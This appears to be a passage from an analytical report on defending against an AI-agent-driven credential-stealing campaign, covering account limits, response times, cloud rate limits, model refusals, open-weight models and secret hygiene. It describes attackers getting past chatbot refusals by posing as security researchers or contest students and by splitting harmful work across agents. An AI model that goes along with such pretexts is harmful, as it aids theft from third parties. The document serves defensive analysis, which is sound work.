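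An intruder with full control of the account can remove the block, so only a separate, better-protected account must be able to change it. Strict limits also cause everyday problems, since an order may fail if somebody forgets to add a new supplier to the list. CISA's less demanding advice is to look for outgoing traffic that differs from a system's normal activity, which would have made this scan visible but wouldn't have stopped it.

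### Responses that wait for a person

A security team on duty around the clock can act within six hours. But the planning and building probably set off few alarms, so the team might have had only the last few hours to respond, and it would have needed part of that time to decide what to do.

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out that an alert may arrive in seconds, but deciding to shut down a system the business depends on can still take an hour (cited in Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*). The hesitation is reasonable because most alarms are false and an unnecessary shutdown costs money.

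In an invented example, an alarm goes off at 2:00 in the morning. An analyst opens it at 2:20 and spends half an hour checking whether the traffic is a scheduled security test. The manager who can authorise a shutdown takes another hour to wake up, ask questions and agree. If the agents steal 1,000 credentials an hour, they have taken about 1,800 by then. A rule that cut off the machine five minutes after the alarm would have limited the loss to about 80.

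Organisations can save some of that time by making the decision in advance. CISA recommends naming people who may take preapproved and tested containment actions during an incident. The analyst in the example could then have acted at 2:50 without waking anyone, by which point about 800 credentials would have been stolen. Automatic suspension would also save the 50 minutes the analyst took.

An automatic rule will sometimes be wrong. A company that sends a newsletter to 50,000 customers may contact thousands of unfamiliar mail servers in a morning, as a scanner would. Blocking only new outgoing connections does less harm in such a case than shutting the machine down, and it leaves the disk and memory available to investigators.

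### The cloud provider

The provider could have enforced similar limits from outside the account, where an intruder can't switch them off. This matters because CISA lists disabled security tools among the signs of an agent-based intrusion.

A provider could slow down an account that suddenly contacts many unfamiliar addresses. If it allowed only ten new addresses a minute until the customer confirmed the traffic, the scanner could reach at most 3,600 systems in six hours. The French-speaking thief in the Cisco Talos files got stolen files from about one target in 170, and at that rate 3,600 targets would yield about 21 victims. If the limit applied to the whole account, changing addresses wouldn't get around it, because the provider knows which customer is using each of its addresses.

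Such a limit would inconvenience customers with a legitimate reason to contact many systems, such as search engines and security researchers. The provider could exempt them after checking them, but a criminal who hijacked one of their accounts would be exempt too. It is unclear whether the host victim's provider had any such limits.

### The maker of the AI model

If the attacker used a commercial chatbot, the chatbot could have refused to help, or its maker could have noticed the misuse and closed the account.

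A refusal by the model would have affected the planning and building most. Refusals are difficult to get right because legitimate security testers make requests similar to those of attackers. Google Cloud describes attackers who exploited this by posing as cybersecurity researchers, or as students in hacking contests, to get information that Gemini would otherwise have withheld. A model might be more likely to refuse a request to collect thousands of strangers' passwords, but an attacker who splits the work among agents need not give the whole request to any one of them.

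Monitoring an account's requests together can catch misuse that a model fails to refuse when it judges each request separately. Google Cloud reports that Google found one attacker's activity and disabled the assets involved. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, then used the case to improve the model's refusals and its classifiers, programs that sort harmful requests from harmless ones.

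Banning the attacker's chatbot account during the six hours might not have stopped the theft, because the scanner could run without the chatbot once it was working. However, no agent could then have repaired the scanner when it failed. A ban the next day would only have hindered the attacker's next campaign. The attacker could also have opened another account or used a stolen API key. With a stolen key, the chatbot's maker would have had to distinguish the attacker's requests from the paying customer's.

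The press accounts don't mention a ban or any other action against the credential thief's chatbot account. If Google had closed the account, it would have had good reason to announce that, as it did when it disrupted the China-linked group's Gemini project. The omission is weak evidence that the chatbot wasn't Gemini.

### UNC6508 and models that no company can watch

Model refusals and account bans have little effect on an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately. Google suspects the China-linked group UNC6508 of doing this in hijacked cloud environments. SiliconANGLE links the group to a years-long campaign against academic, medical and military research institutions.

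With a model like this, no AI company sees the prompts or has an account to close. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the group also gets the computing power for free. Google wrote that the group "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools" (quoted in Gizmodo), which suggests it was still learning.

The owner of the hijacked cloud is then in the best position to notice. A limit on new machines would hardly have affected the credential scan, but it could stop UNC6508, because large models need powerful chips. An organisation that never runs AI models could set its quota for those chips to zero and require a second person to approve any increase.

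Open-weight models also have to be capable enough to carry out an attack. TechInformed reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested whether Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, although the evaluators had deliberately made the network vulnerable and given the model initial access. Moonshot later released the model's files.

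A success rate of one in ten may discourage a spy who wants one particular laboratory's research, because nine failed attempts could alert the target. It matters less to a thief who steals in bulk and can move on to the next server. Scanning for known flaws and copying configuration files also takes far fewer steps than the test did. An open-weight model could therefore probably have handled much of the six-hour campaign, so better refusals in commercial chatbots would have given the third-party victims only limited protection.

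### The third-party victims

The third-party victims couldn't control the host's cloud or the attacker's chatbot, but they could leave less for a scan to find on their own systems. Zorz reports that Roth calls this "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what an attacker can reach to the functions people need for their work. Roth argues that being obscure no longer protects anyone. His reason is that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, but agents are cheap enough to examine a small firm's forgotten subdomains, old programming interfaces and even archived copies of its website.

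Fixing known flaws would have been the most useful step. If the agents used React2Shell, which is plausible but unconfirmed, an updated server would have been safe from that attack. Updates must be quick because Google saw attackers exploiting React2Shell within days of its disclosure in December 2025. Still, by the second quarter of 2026, server owners had been able to install the fix for about four months. CISA advises organisations that can't update a system promptly to consider taking it offline or adding other protection.

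An update doesn't cancel credentials that a thief has already copied. A company that finds it was vulnerable also has to replace every password and key on the server, including those for other companies' services.

Attackers don't need a software flaw to steal secrets that anyone can read. The FBI found that ARTEX users had obtained administrators' passwords from code that websites send to every visitor's browser. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that the same tool has searched public code for secrets. It is safer to keep secrets in a separate store that gives each one to the right program when it is needed. CyberInsider also recommends treating AI agents' configuration files as sensitive, because they can contain secrets too.

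When a secret does leak, the owner should replace it before cleaning up the file, because copies may already exist. Many owners never replace it, which gives thieves plenty of time to use it. GitGuardian, which sells leak detection and so benefits from alarming figures, reported in 2025 that 70% of the valid secrets it had found in public code in 2022 still worked. That figure covers only public leaks. Owners may be even less likely to notice when a scanner copies a key from a server.

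Automatic revocation works even when the owner isn't paying attention. GitHub searches public code for strings that look like keys and alerts the services that issued them, some of which cancel the keys immediately. This would have protected victims whose keys were on GitHub, but not those whose keys came from a private file on a server. An investigator who recovers stolen keys could help the second group by sending the keys to the issuing services, which can cancel them without waiting for each owner to reply.

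Restricting where a key works can help even before anyone discovers the theft. If a database accepts a key only from the owner's servers, a thief can't use it from anywhere else. Making credentials expire is less reliable against a fast attacker, because an automated system can test and use a one-hour token within minutes of stealing it.

### Which measures have evidence behind them?

On 30 October, Google and Mandiant published a long remediation guide for intrusions that use ARTEX and similar tools. CISA recommends it alongside its own shorter list. Evidence from real intrusions supports some items on CISA's list better than others.

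There is good evidence for narrow permissions, prompt updates and replacing old keys, because attackers have repeatedly exploited systems that lacked these protections. CISA's list doesn't mention replacing keys separately. In one ARTEX intrusion, the attacker forged an administrator's access token with authentication keys that the victim hadn't replaced. CISA also recommends dividing networks into separate zones and storing logs centrally. Both are good general practice, but they would have done little to prevent this theft, since the agents were stealing from other people's systems. Central logs would mainly have helped Mandiant afterwards.

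Even the better evidence shows only that attackers used a weakness. It doesn't prove that fixing the weakness would have stopped them, because an agent can try another method when one fails. Zorz notes that CISA considers none of its measures sufficient alone.

The FBI describes one defence that worked during an ARTEX intrusion. Endpoint protection, security software that runs on each computer and can block suspicious actions automatically, stopped several attempts to reach the servers that control logins across a Windows network. But the FBI also saw attackers use ARTEX to list the Windows machines that lacked one such product, CrowdStrike Falcon. If an organisation protects only some of its machines, the agents may therefore concentrate on the rest.
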